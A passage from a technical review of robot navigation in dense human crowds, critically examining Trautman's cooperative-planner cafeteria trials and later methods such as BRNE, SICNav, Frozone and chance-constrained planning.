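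In the corridor example, suppose the woman walks on until her separate chance of going straight has risen to 95%. The combination in which the robot goes straight and she steps aside now scores 0.03, compared with 0.26 for the one in which the robot steps aside, so the robot gives way.

It needs time and space to do this. If the woman walks at 1.3 metres per second and the robot at 0.3, and they start four metres apart, they meet after two and a half seconds. The robot can replan about 25 times before then, and it can stop within half a second. A faster robot would have less time to find out that she wasn't going to move. The cafeteria robot stopped moving forward if a collision was still imminent, so even a planner that expects cooperation needs to be able to halt.

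People also have to notice the robot before they can make way for it. The first version used in the cafeteria was a low base with a camera on a single arm, and customers hardly saw it when the crowd was denser than 0.3 people per square metre. Trautman filled it out to about the size of a human torso and added a tablet for a face, about four feet up, and a sun hat.

### The test on recorded crowds

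Before going into the cafeteria, he ran the interacting planner on the same ten scenes from the Zurich doorway video as the noncooperative planner. Its paths averaged about 370 pixels long, slightly shorter than the real pedestrians' and about 8% shorter than the noncooperative planner's. It took a shorter path than the pedestrian in seven of the ten runs. Its closest approach to anybody averaged 23 pixels, compared with 21 for the pedestrians and 28 for the noncooperative planner.

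The people in the video had made room for a real pedestrian, so the test showed only that the interacting planner predicted they would. Trautman accepted that only live trials could show whether people would make room for a robot.

### The cafeteria trials

He held the trials in Caltech's Chandler dining hall over about three months. The robot had to travel six metres across the floor, between a pizza station and a buffet, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. People crossed its path from every side on their way to the food. Signs at the entrances warned them about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Three pairs of ceiling cameras tracked everyone, so the robot didn't have to detect people from inside the crowd.

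The trials compared five ways of driving:

- The *noncooperative planner* had detailed forecasts of where people were heading, but expected no reaction to the robot.
- The basic interacting planner used the joint model with simpler forecasts, in which each person had one goal.
- The *multi-goal* interacting planner combined the joint model with the detailed forecasts. These covered several possible destinations, such as the pizza station followed by the soda fountain, and gave more weight to the ones that fitted a person's path so far.
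- The reactive planner was the simple one that picked a speed and drove straight ahead, or halted if no speed passed its collision test.
- Six people steered the robot by remote control, as an upper limit on what a planner might achieve.

Trautman reports 488 runs: 126, 89, 108, 80 and 85, in the order of the list. He describes them as completed, but some ended in an emergency stop. He attempted around 800 runs, and in his account of the experiments he doesn't explain what happened to the other 300 or so.

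A run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot. This happened in 80 of the 126 noncooperative runs (63%), 25 of the 89 basic interacting runs (28%) and 21 of the 108 multi-goal runs (19%). The noncooperative planner was unsafe 3.3 times as often as the multi-goal planner.

The gap between the noncooperative and multi-goal planners is far too large to be due to chance. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 33 to 55 percentage points. The gap between the two interacting planners could easily be due to chance, since its interval is about −3 to 21 points. Good forecasts of people's destinations may have helped, but we can't tell from these numbers.

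The basic interacting planner is better evidence that cooperation helps, because it was safer than the noncooperative planner even though its forecasts of each person were cruder. This is roughly what we would expect from Trautman's argument about perfect prediction.

### How much safer was it?

The overall percentages combine sparse and dense crowds, in proportions that differed between planners. The thesis groups the runs by average crowd density, and the table shows unsafe runs out of all runs in each group, from sparsest to densest.

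| Group | Noncooperative | Basic interacting | Multi-goal interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

Going by the text of the thesis, group 3 has around 0.3 people per square metre, group 5 around 0.6, and groups 7 and 8 roughly 0.8 or more.

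Only 41% of the noncooperative planner's runs were in the three sparsest groups, compared with 69% of the multi-goal planner's. Every planner did worse in denser crowds, so this difference inflates the overall gap. If the multi-goal planner had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, with its own failure rate in each group unchanged, it would have been unsafe about 32% of the time. The noncooperative planner would then have been unsafe twice as often, rather than 3.3 times as often. If the noncooperative planner had instead faced the multi-goal planner's mix, the ratio would have been 2.4.

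This adjustment may overcorrect. Density is averaged over the whole run, and an emergency stop ends the run early, perhaps when the crowd is thickest, while a run that continues may end in a thinner crowd. Failed runs could therefore fall into denser groups partly because they failed. "Two to three times as safe" seems a fair summary. The multi-goal planner's advantage is clearest at medium densities (groups 3 to 5), where it was unsafe in 10 of 48 runs, compared with 41 of 59 for the noncooperative planner.

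### What the emergency stops measured

Trautman himself decided whether a run was unsafe, walking within a few metres of the robot. He stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or object and neither side seemed to be making progress towards avoiding a collision. In a crowd of one person per square metre, about three people will be within a metre of the robot at any moment, so in dense crowds the decision to stop it depended almost entirely on his judgement of progress. He had invented two of the planners, and he doesn't describe hiding from himself which one was running or assigning them to runs at random.

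None of this means he was unfair. He says he tried to keep the same presence on every run, and he accepts that walking nearby probably affected how the crowd behaved. He couldn't let the robot hit people to get a cleaner measurement. But the result would be easier to trust if a second person who didn't know which planner was running had made the stopping decisions.

Most of the noncooperative planner's failures also weren't cases of standing still. It had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so it often crept along the walls at the edge of the test area, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to keep clear of them. Trautman counts this as freezing, and it fits the part of his definition about unnecessary manoeuvres. But how often such a detour ends in an emergency stop depends on the building and the robot's steering. In an open square, the same planner might have taken a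 long way round and arrived safely.

The two kinds of planner differed in how they treated uncertainty as well as in whether they expected cooperation. The noncooperative planner used only the most probable path for each person, while the interacting planners sampled many. He chose this design because he believed that a noncooperative planner with uncertain forecasts was bound to do worse, but that belief relies on the faulty last step of his proof. A noncooperative planner that sampled many paths might have done better or worse than the one he tested.

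In a dense crowd, the reactive planner hardly moved until people moved away, so none of its runs had an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. It is the closest thing in the trials to a robot frozen by a hard safety test. But its results are weak evidence about whether cooperation would have helped, because it could only drive in a straight line and couldn't go round anybody. The safety comparison leaves it out, so we don't know how often it needed an emergency stop.

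### As good as a human driver?

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2013), a conference paper on the same 488 runs, repeats the thesis's claim that the multi-goal planner performed comparably with human drivers at densities near one person per square metre. That claim is hard to reconcile with the safety results. According to the thesis, all the planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, and the multi-goal planner needed an emergency stop in all five of its runs in the two densest groups.

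The claim that the robot performs like a human driver seems to rest on travel times. One plot covers 87 multi-goal runs, exactly the number left after removing the 21 unsafe ones. Arriving in good time when nobody has to stop the robot isn't the same as performing like a human driver. Trautman also had little data from dense crowds, so he pooled all runs from 0.6 to 1.0 people per square metre. According to the table, that pool can include at most about ten multi-goal runs, probably none of them from above 0.8.

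The human drivers had no comparable safety score, since "by definition" they never had to be emergency stopped. They could get close to somebody, change their minds and back away within the same run. According to the thesis, they also outperformed the autonomous planners at every density.

A more generous reading is that "near one" refers to the busiest moments of a run. One picture in the thesis, from a successful multi-goal run, shows the robot among 20 people in ten square metres, which is twice that density. A run with a moderate average density could well include such a moment. We would then know that the robot sometimes got through a very dense patch, but not how often.

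When Trautman described the results again in 2017, he reported the threefold difference in safety for densities from 0.1 to 0.7 people per square metre. That range fits the data much better.

### Has anybody repeated the trials?

No independent team seems to have tested an interacting planner and a noncooperative one in the same natural crowd and counted the failures. Later papers often repeat the conclusion, which can make it look better supported than it is. For example, Fan and colleagues describe a model of joint collision avoidance as a prerequisite for effective navigation in dense crowds, but they are citing earlier arguments.

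Trautman's later work also moved away from the cafeteria model. In *Move Beyond Trajectories*, Sun, Baldini, Trautman and colleagues still treat cooperation as necessary but doubt that linking individual paths captures the right things about people.

The closest field trial I would set beside the cafeteria is a study from Switzerland.

*Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (Paez-Granados, He and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 110 trials in the streets of Lausanne, including 15 at a Christmas market where the density reached nearly one person per square metre. The robot, Qolo, is a powered device that carries a standing person. It used reactive controllers, which steer around people from moment to moment without any model of cooperation. In the densest tests, its relative time to goal, which measures how quickly it arrives compared with a run on an empty street,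 fell by only 10%.

This can be reconciled with the cafeteria result, in which the reactive planner made no progress above 0.55, because the Lausanne controllers could steer and allowed light contact. If the robot touched somebody, it limited the force and slid past. In the cafeteria, a robot that close to a person and making no visible progress would have been emergency-stopped. Qolo's rider probably affected people's behaviour too, since pedestrians may make way for a person more readily than for a machine. In many of the trials, the rider also chose the direction.

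The densities aren't quite comparable either, because the Lausanne figure of nearly one is the highest the robot's own sensors recorded, while the cafeteria figures are averages over a run. Paez-Granados and colleagues also didn't test an interacting planner, so their results can't show whether expecting cooperation would have helped. They do suggest that the limit of 0.55 came from using a planner that could only go straight ahead or stop, and that other reactive planners can get through denser crowds.

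## How do later planners account for people's reactions?

The cafeteria planner assumed everyone would avoid a collision in the same way, by an amount Trautman had set in advance. Later planners base their estimates of how far people will move on the spread of people's likely paths, on people's interest in avoiding a collision, or on a standard rule of avoidance. Other researchers have tried to rely less on cooperation by steering the robot away from trouble early or letting it ask people to move.

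### Willingness to move, read from the forecast

Trautman and Patel built their 2020 planner on Trautman's idea that each person's forecast already shows how flexible they are. The forecast is a Gaussian process, or a weighted mixture of several if the person might pass on either side. Its mean path represents the person's *intent*, and the covariance around it represents their *flexibility*, or willingness to compromise on that path.

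They prove that, in a model of this kind, the term linking the robot's forecast to a person's can depend only on those means and covariances, which rules out extra settings such as the repulsion distance in the cafeteria model. The theorem keeps the statistics consistent, but it can't show that covariance measures willingness to move.

The planner works in four steps:

1. It forecasts the robot's path and each person's path separately.
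2. It scores combinations of paths. A combination scores well if the robot keeps clear of people and everyone stays close to their intent.
3. It starts from several guesses near the mean paths and improves each one with Newton's method, a standard way of climbing to a nearby peak.
4. It carries out the first step of the robot's best path and plans again, which takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

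The score is

$$\sum_{i,t,\tau}\log\!\Big(1-e^{-d_{i,t,\tau}^2/2\sigma_{i,t,\tau}^2}\Big)\;-\;\tfrac12 D_R^2\;-\;\tfrac12\sum_i D_i^2.$$

Here $d_{i,t,\tau}$ is the distance between the robot at time $t$ and person $i$ at time $\tau$, and $\sigma^2_{i,t,\tau}$ comes from adding the covariances of their forecasts. $D_R$ and $D_i$ measure how far the robot and person $i$ stray from their intended paths, in units of their own flexibility.

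Suppose a robot and a man will collide unless their paths are 50 centimetres further apart. The forecast of the robot's path has a sideways standard deviation of 25 centimetres, and the forecast of the man's path has one of 50. The best-scoring plan divides the 50 centimetres in proportion to the variances, which are in the ratio one to four, so the robot moves 10 centimetres and the man is predicted to move 40.

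This is reasonable if his forecast is wide because he is easy-going. But it could also be wide because the camera is noisy, or because he is wandering while reading his phone, in which case the planner would expect the most help from somebody who is unlikely to notice the robot. Trautman and Patel call their own model of flexibility "impoverished".

They tested it on part of the ETH recordings, using the same method as Trautman's earlier test. The table shows the results for 181 stretches of about ten metres.

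| | Came within 21 cm of someone | Path over 25% longer than the pedestrian's | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0% | – | 8.7 m |
| 2020 planner | 5% | 1% | 8.9 m |
| Same score, best of 100,000 random samples | 17% | 62% | 13.3 m |
| Dynamic window approach | 24% | 48% | 12.1 m |

The difference between the second and third rows suggests that the search matters as much as the model. Random sampling rarely finds a combination in which everyone makes room, so the robot takes long detours even though its score rewards cooperation.

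Trautman and Patel describe the planner as competitive with humans. Its paths were close in length to people's, but in about nine of the 181 runs it broke the paper's distance threshold by coming closer to someone than any two people in the recording came to each other. The crowd was also fairly sparse, at around 0.2 people per square metre.

As in the earlier test, the recorded people couldn't react to the robot. Simulated people can instead give way too easily, which is how Trautman and Patel explain why the random-sampling version had no collisions in a crowd simulator. They say that a test on recordings can rule a planner out but can't show that it will work, and they had not yet run a real-world test.

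### A game in which people have their own aims

In *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object that joint models treat the robot and the crowd as if they shared one objective. In their planner, each party has its own objective, which is to avoid collisions and stay close to the path it would have taken anyway.

The planner looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody would do better by changing only their own. If everyone's strategy is a single definite path, the robot plans as if people will follow the predicted paths exactly, which Sun and colleagues consider too assertive. They instead use *mixed strategies*, in which each party has a probability distribution over paths, so the robot's plan allows for some uncertainty about what people will do.

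The method, called BRNE, starts with a distribution of likely paths for the robot and each person. For each in turn, it lowers the probability of paths that are likely to lead to a collision with someone else, and it repeats this until the distributions settle.

A simplified version of the corridor example shows the effect. The robot and the woman again start with 70% and 80% chances of going straight. Suppose a meeting carries a penalty of 2, so that each update multiplies one party's original weight for going straight by $e^{-2p}$, where $p$ is the other's current chance of going straight, and then rescales that party's weights to add up to 1. The first update lowers the robot's chance to 32%, and the next lowers the woman's to 68%. After several more, they settle at 39% and 65%. The robot will probably step aside, and it still predicts that she will probably go straight.

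Finding such an equilibrium is usually far too slow for a robot, even with only three players. Sun and colleagues avoid this by designing a game for crowds, and they prove that their updates reach its global equilibrium. The program runs in real time on a low-power computer, and they demonstrated it on a four-legged robot among real people. They also report human-level performance in tests on recordings of pedestrians, though such tests have the usual limits of recorded data.

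The model still assumes that everyone is trying to avoid the robot. In the example, it lowered the woman's chance of going straight from 80% to 65% before she had done anything. If she hasn't seen the robot, the chance should have stayed at 80%.

### People inside the robot's own calculation

*SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023; published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025) uses a more definite model of how people react. It assumes that each person follows ORCA, the rule that has each party do half the work of avoiding a collision, and builds that rule into the robot's planner.

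SICNav uses *model predictive control*, a form of receding-horizon planning that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Its logic is as follows:

1. The planner considers a series of commands for the robot.
2. At each step of that plan, it works out the velocity that each person would choose under ORCA, given where the robot and everyone else would be.
3. It requires the robot to stay at least a set distance from every predicted person.
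4. Among the plans that pass, it looks for the one that brings the robot closest to its goal with the least control effort.

This is a *bilevel* problem, because each person's optimisation sits inside the robot's. Samavi and colleagues replace each inner problem with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which its best answer must satisfy. This produces one larger problem, in which the solver adjusts the robot's plan and people's reactions together. In a tight crowd, ORCA may leave a simulated person with no permitted velocity. The model then relaxes that person's limits as little as it can.

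The forecast of people's movements changes with the robot's plan, so the planner can look for openings that appear only if the robot moves forward. In simulation, the robot sometimes waited for others to pass and sometimes got them to move out of its way. Samavi and colleagues also found that the planner navigated better than a baseline method in laboratory tests with a real robot.

*Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) reports a later deployment with nearly 7 kilometres of autonomous driving in two hours, in indoor and outdoor places that were new to the system. The average speed was about one metre per second, more than three times the top speed of the cafeteria robot. Samavi and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary, and we can't tell from the distance alone how often people had to get out of the way.

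ORCA's half share is a weak limit on what the robot can expect from people, because it applies afresh at each step. If the robot holds its course, the model predicts that a person will make half of the necessary change in the first step, then half of the remainder in the next. Leaving aside changes in the geometry, the person has made 50% of the change after one step, 75% after two and 88% after three, so the robot can leave nearly all of it to them.

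SICNav's cost formula counts the robot's distance from its goal and its control effort, but not people's detours. A plan that pushes three people towards the wall therefore gets the same score as one that doesn't, if the robot's own movement is the same.

### What if somebody doesn't make way?

A robot that relies on people yielding could do harm in two ways. If people notice it and move, it may learn or calculate that it can always push through. If somebody hasn't noticed it, the robot may drive into them. These dangers led Trautman to reject a forecast in which everybody yields.

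SICNav's minimum distance is only a partial safeguard. The planner measures it from where it predicts people will be after they react, so a plan can meet the minimum and still lead to a collision with someone who keeps walking straight. The robot has to detect the mistake and replan in time. At one metre per second, a robot four metres from a person walking towards it at 1.3 metres per second has about 1.7 seconds before they meet, whereas the cafeteria robot would have had 2.5 seconds.

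Trautman replied that the robot would update its forecast when people failed to cooperate. Sun and colleagues keep some uncertainty in the forecast from the start. How much either approach helps depends partly on how often people fail to cooperate. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) measured this in a laboratory in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*.

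Pairs of volunteers built towers of blocks at small tables in a square workspace, 3.5 metres on each side, while a robot moved between the tables. The final data covered 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse. The robot's top speed was 0.3 metres per second at both sites.

For each encounter, they calculated how much each party did to avoid a future collision. A positive score means the party moved to avoid a collision, a negative score means it moved closer to one, and zero means it did nothing to avoid one or had none to avoid.

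| Site | Robot | Robot's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Stretch, 24.5 kg | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | PR2, 227 kg | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites, people did significantly less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them. In Michigan, people made a collision slightly more likely on average. They often ignored the small robot and reached around it for their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck near a table and blocked their way.

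Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, but they can't be sure because the sites also differed in other ways. People concentrating on a task in a small room may also behave differently from people walking down a corridor. Still, the result is a serious problem for any planner that assumes an equal split.

### Do better forecasts improve navigation?

The volunteers completed five trials, each with a different forecasting method in the same robot controller. In one trial, the robot ignored people. In another, it assumed that they would stand still, and in another, that they would keep their current velocity. One of the remaining two trials used a neural network called the Human Scene Transformer. The other used CoHAN, which plans the robot's and people's paths together and assumes that both sides cooperate.

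Stratton and colleagues measured forecast accuracy by *average displacement error*, the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions, which is the standard measure in research on predicting human movement. People, and the human-robot teams as a whole, completed slightly fewer goals per second when the error was lower, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The error also had no significant link to how uncomfortable or overworked people said they felt.

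One reason is that the average distance between predicted and actual positions doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong. Suppose a woman will reach a crossing point in two seconds. If the robot expects her in three, it may pull out in front of her, but if it expects her in one, it will probably wait. Both forecasts could have the same average error.

CoHAN's results fit the finding about cooperation. Its average error was 0.95 metres in Toulouse but 1.51 metres in Michigan, where people cooperated less. No other method's error differed as much between sites.

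Surprisingly, the robot that ignored people had higher team productivity than either the neural network or CoHAN, and people moved more smoothly around it. Some found it more predictable, but people also reported more discomfort than with the neural network. A slow robot can get more done by leaving all the avoidance to people, even if they don't enjoy it, which is close to the exploitation that worried Trautman.

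Given these results, an engineer who picks a forecasting method by its average error has no good reason to expect the robot to navigate better. A much better forecast might still help. The average errors at the two sites ranged from 0.93 to 1.51 metres, in a room only 3.5 metres across, so the study compared poor forecasts with somewhat worse ones.

### Changing how far ahead the robot looks

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, limit how much cooperation the robot assumes from each person and let it change how far ahead it predicts as it moves. With a short horizon, the robot may enter a crowd that is about to close around it, while a long horizon brings back the problem of vague forecasts.

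Their planner has three parts:

1. A neural network looks at each person's recent path and labels the person cooperative or uncooperative.
2. A second network chooses how many steps ahead to plan, from one up to a fixed maximum. It learned to do this by *reinforcement learning*, a method of training by trial and error with rewards.
3. Model predictive control plans over that horizon and keeps a wider margin around people labelled uncooperative.

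Suppose the margins are 20 centimetres for a cooperative person and 50 for an uncooperative one. A robot half a metre wide needs a gap of 90 centimetres between two cooperative people, but 1.5 metres between two uncooperative ones. The wider margin protects people who won't move, but it also rules out gaps the robot could use, so it could bring freezing back.

The planner assumes that everyone will keep their current velocity rather than react to its plan. It uses the label only to decide how close it may come to people. In that respect, it is a noncooperative planner with adjustable margins.

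Shi and colleagues tested their planner in simulation with 20 pedestrians, all of whom ignored the robot in the hardest setting and ten of whom reacted to it in the easiest. The table compares the planner with ORCA and with GST-RL, a learned policy that predicts people's paths, over 250 cases in each setting.

| Planner | Pedestrians who react | Collisions | Timeouts | Time spent too close to people |
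|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 10 of 20 | 7.2% | 8.0% | 24% |
| ORCA | none | 24.4% | 9.2% | 28% |
| GST-RL | 10 of 20 | 5.6% | 4.8% | 12% |
| GST-RL | none | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13% |
| Optimal horizon | 10 of 20 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Optimal horizon | none | 11.6% | 0.8% | 26% |

ORCA shows the danger of expecting people to help avoid collisions. When nobody reacted, it collided in almost a quarter of its runs, more than three times as often as when half the crowd did. The optimal-horizon planner was much safer than ORCA, but its collision rate still rose fourfold without people's cooperation.

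Shi and colleagues' planner halved collisions compared with the best earlier method, as they say, but only when half the crowd reacted. When nobody reacted, it collided in 29 runs and GST-RL in 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Its clearest advantage was that it timed out less often, but it also spent about twice as much time as GST-RL within the safety distance of people.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing the horizon, because Shi and colleagues describe tests that remove the horizon choice and the cooperation labels one at a time but don't report the results. They also don't give figures for the real-robot experiments mentioned in their abstract. The training labels also came from the simulation, and it may be harder to tell whether a real person who hasn't reacted yet is stubborn or just hasn't noticed the robot.

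### Steering away before the gap closes

Frozone, the method from Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, avoids the question of cooperation by turning away early. It works in four steps:

1. A depth camera tracks the people in front of the robot. The program picks out those who could block it, mainly people walking across towards its line of travel or straight at it.
2. It predicts where each of them will be after a short interval, assuming that people walk more slowly when they have less space ahead.
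3. It draws the smallest convex shape that contains those positions, as if stretching a rubber band around them. This is the *potential freezing zone*. For one person, it is a circle.
4. If the robot is heading into the zone and would come too close to the nearest person, it turns by the smaller of two angles. One takes it just outside the zone. The other points it at where the nearest person is now, so that it passes behind them once they have walked on.

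A robot that turns towards a person's current position avoids them only if they keep walking. If they stop to check a message, they will be directly in front of the robot, which will have to detect this and turn again.

In one simulated test, a pedestrian started three metres from the robot, walked towards it at one metre per second and stopped in front of it. The dynamic window approach and two learned policies froze in every attempt, which meant being stuck or oscillating for more than ten seconds. When the pedestrian started four metres away, these three methods froze in 81% to 100% of attempts. Frozone did not freeze in any attempt at either distance.

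Sathyamoorthy and colleagues measured freezing only in scenes with a single pedestrian. This is a useful test of an uncooperative person, but their claim that Frozone cut freezing by more than 80% is limited evidence about crowds. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached its goal in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the dynamic window approach. In a scene with five people moving at random, one of the learned policies succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for Frozone.

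At crowd densities above one person per square metre, the program stops using the freezing zone and hands control to a learned policy. Early steering needs open space, which a dense crowd may not have.

### Asking people to move

A robot can also tell people that it wants to get past. Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, trained a simulated robot to choose between going round people and beeping at them. Beeping could alert somebody who hasn't seen the robot, which a better forecast can't do.

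They describe the choice as a social dilemma. If the robot never beeps, it keeps giving way and arrives late. If it beeps all the time, it disrupts the flow of the crowd until nobody has room to move. The training therefore penalises both beeping near people and getting too close to them. With $d$ as the distance to the nearest person in metres, the penalties are

- $0.2\,(1 - d)$ for beeping with somebody less than a metre away;
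- $0.5\,(0.2 - d)$ for coming within 20 centimetres of somebody without beeping.

Nishimura and Yonetani gave the penalty for getting too close the larger weight, 0.5, so that it would exceed the penalty for beeping. But the beeping penalty starts much further out, so it is larger at every distance. At 10 centimetres, the penalty is 0.18 for beeping and 0.05 for staying quiet. A collision has a separate penalty of 0.25.

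The tests compared L2B with SARL, the learned policy it extends, in 500 simulated cases for each crowd size. The pedestrians started around a circle with a four-metre radius and walked to the opposite side, so everyone met near the middle.

| Pedestrians | L2B collisions | SARL collisions | L2B timeouts | SARL timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
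| 15 | 11.8% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 11.6% |

Beeping almost eliminated timeouts, but with 10 or 15 pedestrians, the robot that could beep collided nearly twice as often as the one that couldn't. With 20, it had fewer timeouts and fewer collisions.

The simulated pedestrians always reacted to a beep by moving away from the robot. Real people might freeze, turn round to see what made the noise, or have headphones on. Even in the simulation, too much beeping led to collisions when the people in front of the robot had little room to move.

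## What is gained and lost by loosening the safety limits?

An engineer can also free a frozen robot by making its safety test less strict, without changing how it predicts people's reactions. The planner might ignore some of the uncertainty in its forecasts, accept a small chance of collision, or penalise paths that pass close to people rather than ruling them out. Each of these changes gives the robot more paths to choose from but weakens what the engineer can guarantee about its behaviour.

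### Counting on later measurements

The further ahead a robot forecasts a person's position, the less certain the forecast is, but the robot will take many more measurements before it reaches that person. Du Toit and Burdick, in *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments* (2010), built a planner that accounts for these future measurements.

A new measurement shifts the centre of the robot's estimate by an amount the robot can't predict. It also narrows the spread of the estimate, by an amount the robot can often calculate in advance. Du Toit and Burdick's planner therefore assumes that every future measurement will match its current best guess. The predicted path stays the same, but the uncertainty around it stops growing.

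In their simulations, the robot measures positions every half second with an error of 10 centimetres. Without future measurements, the standard error of a person's predicted position, in each direction, grows to about 1 metre after five seconds and 2.7 metres after ten. With them, the error stays below 14 centimetres.

The planner limits the chance of hitting each person at each moment to 1%. The robot and the simulated people are discs one metre across, so they touch when their centres are a metre apart. Du Toit and Burdick calculated how far apart the centres must be to meet the limit, which depends on the combined error in the two positions:

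| Combined position error | Distance between centres |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.7 m | 2.3 m |
| 1.0 m | 2.8 m |
| 2.2 m | 4.2 m |

In one test, two people came towards the robot side by side, four metres apart. A path down the middle passes two metres from each, which is enough only if the combined error is below about half a metre. The ordinary planner went round both, and the new one planned a path between them. In 200 runs with two people crossing in front of the robot, the new planner's path was shorter in 72% and at least 10% shorter in 37.5%. Du Toit and Burdick don't report how often either planner collided.

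The 14 centimetres is a measure of how well the robot will know a person's position when it gets there, not how well it can predict that position now. If everyone in the first test moves at one metre per second, they meet after about six seconds. The robot's current prediction of each person's sideways position at that moment has a standard error of about 1.3 metres, so there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one of them will be blocking the middle. The plan is safe only if the robot can still stop or turn when it discovers that someone is in the way, and meeting the 1% limit doesn't show that it can.

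The cafeteria trials give some evidence of how a planner with narrow forecasts performs among real people. Trautman's noncooperative planner, which he considered highly similar to Du Toit's approach, needed an emergency stop in most of its runs.

### Sharing out a risk budget

If the forecast error follows a bell curve, no distance makes a collision impossible, so a planner that banned every possible collision would never move. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a collision instead. In the simplest case, a person is on one side of the robot and their predicted position has a standard error of $\sigma$. To keep the risk at or below $\delta$, the robot must leave a margin of

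$$m = z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma,$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the number of standard errors that a bell-curve error exceeds with probability $\delta$. For a risk of 5%, it is 1.645. If the position error is 0.5 metres, the margin is 0.82 metres.

A plan carries a separate risk for each person at each time step. The chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of these risks, so a planner can keep the total below 5% by dividing the 5% among all the people and time steps. The table shows how this affects the margin. The third column gives the gap that a robot half a metre wide needs between two people, and the last gives the densest crowd it could drive straight through if people half a metre wide stood in a square grid.

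| How the 5% is divided | Margin | Gap needed | Densest crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at one moment | 0.82 m | 2.1 m | 0.14 people/m² |
| Ten people at one moment | 1.29 m | 3.1 m | 0.08 people/m² |
| Ten people over ten time steps | 1.65 m | 3.8 m | 0.05 people/m² |

Under the full division, the robot freezes again at about one-seventh of the crowd density (0.4 people per square metre) at which Trautman's human drivers still managed reasonably well.

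Cutting the risk for each person and moment to a hundredth of its previous level only doubles the margin, because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. But people sometimes turn round suddenly to greet a friend. If they do so more often than the curve predicts, the real risk at a margin of 1.65 metres will be well above the planned 0.05%.

Dividing the budget equally over time is also stricter than necessary. Somebody who blocks the robot's path at one moment will probably still be there a tenth of a second later, so the ten time steps mostly count the same risk repeatedly. If all ten counted the same risk, the robot would need only the 1.29-metre margin. But the risks from separate people can add up. If ten people each pose an independent risk of 0.5%, the total is 4.9%, almost the full budget.

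A planner can also divide the risk budget unequally. If one of the ten people is close to the robot and the other nine are across the room, the planner could allow a risk of 4.1% for the near person and 0.1% for each of the others. The near person's margin would then fall from 1.29 metres to 0.87. The margin for the others would rise to 1.55 metres, which doesn't hinder the robot while they are far away. In a dense crowd, however, several people are close at once, so the planner has no spare risk to reassign.

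Another option is to cap the risk of hitting each person at each time step, instead of dividing a total risk among them. Du Toit and Burdick set this cap at 1%. With ten people and ten steps, the allowed risks add up to 100%, so the cap doesn't usefully limit the risk of the plan as a whole.

Even a properly divided budget covers only one plan, and the robot gets a new budget whenever it replans. If it used the full 5% on each of 20 successive stretches of a journey, it would have a 64% chance of a collision along the way. Most stretches would use far less than 5%, but a hospital can't work out from the limit on each plan how many collisions to expect in a year.

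### Putting a price on coming too close

A planner with a hard constraint has no answer when every path breaks it. *Slack variables* avoid this by letting the planner break the constraint at a cost. If $u$ is the robot's plan, $J(u)$ is its ordinary cost, and $d_i(u)$ is its smallest distance from person $i$, the planner solves

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; J(u)+\rho\sum_i s_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_i(u)\ge d_{\text{safe}}-s_i,\quad s_i\ge 0.$$

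The slack $s_i$ is how far the robot intrudes into the required distance $d_{\text{safe}}$ around person $i$, and $\rho$ is the penalty for each metre of intrusion.

Suppose the robot can reach its goal at a cost of 2 by coming 30 centimetres too close to somebody, or wait at a cost of 6. A penalty of ρ per metre raises the cost of going to 2 + 0.3ρ, so the robot goes if ρ is 10 and waits if ρ is 20. To keep it from waiting indefinitely, the engineer could raise the cost of waiting over time, say by 0.1 per second. With ρ at 20, the robot would then push past after 20 seconds.

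Whether the robot intrudes depends on the shape of the penalty as well as its size. Suppose each metre of intrusion saves the robot 2 units of detour. With the penalty above, the robot never intrudes if ρ is more than 2 and a permitted path exists. Many planners instead penalise the square of the intrusion, $\rho s^2$, so very small intrusions add almost no penalty. The robot then comes $2/(2\rho)$ metres too close, or 10 centimetres if ρ is 10, even when it has plenty of room to go round.

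Neither version guarantees a minimum distance, since a large enough benefit can justify any intrusion. An engineer can add a hard inner limit, so that the robot may enter somebody's personal space but may not touch them. The planner can then run out of permitted paths again, though less often.

### When ORCA has no permitted velocity

When no velocity lies on the permitted side of every neighbour's line, ORCA picks the one whose worst violation is smallest:

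$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\;\max_i\; v_i(u),$$

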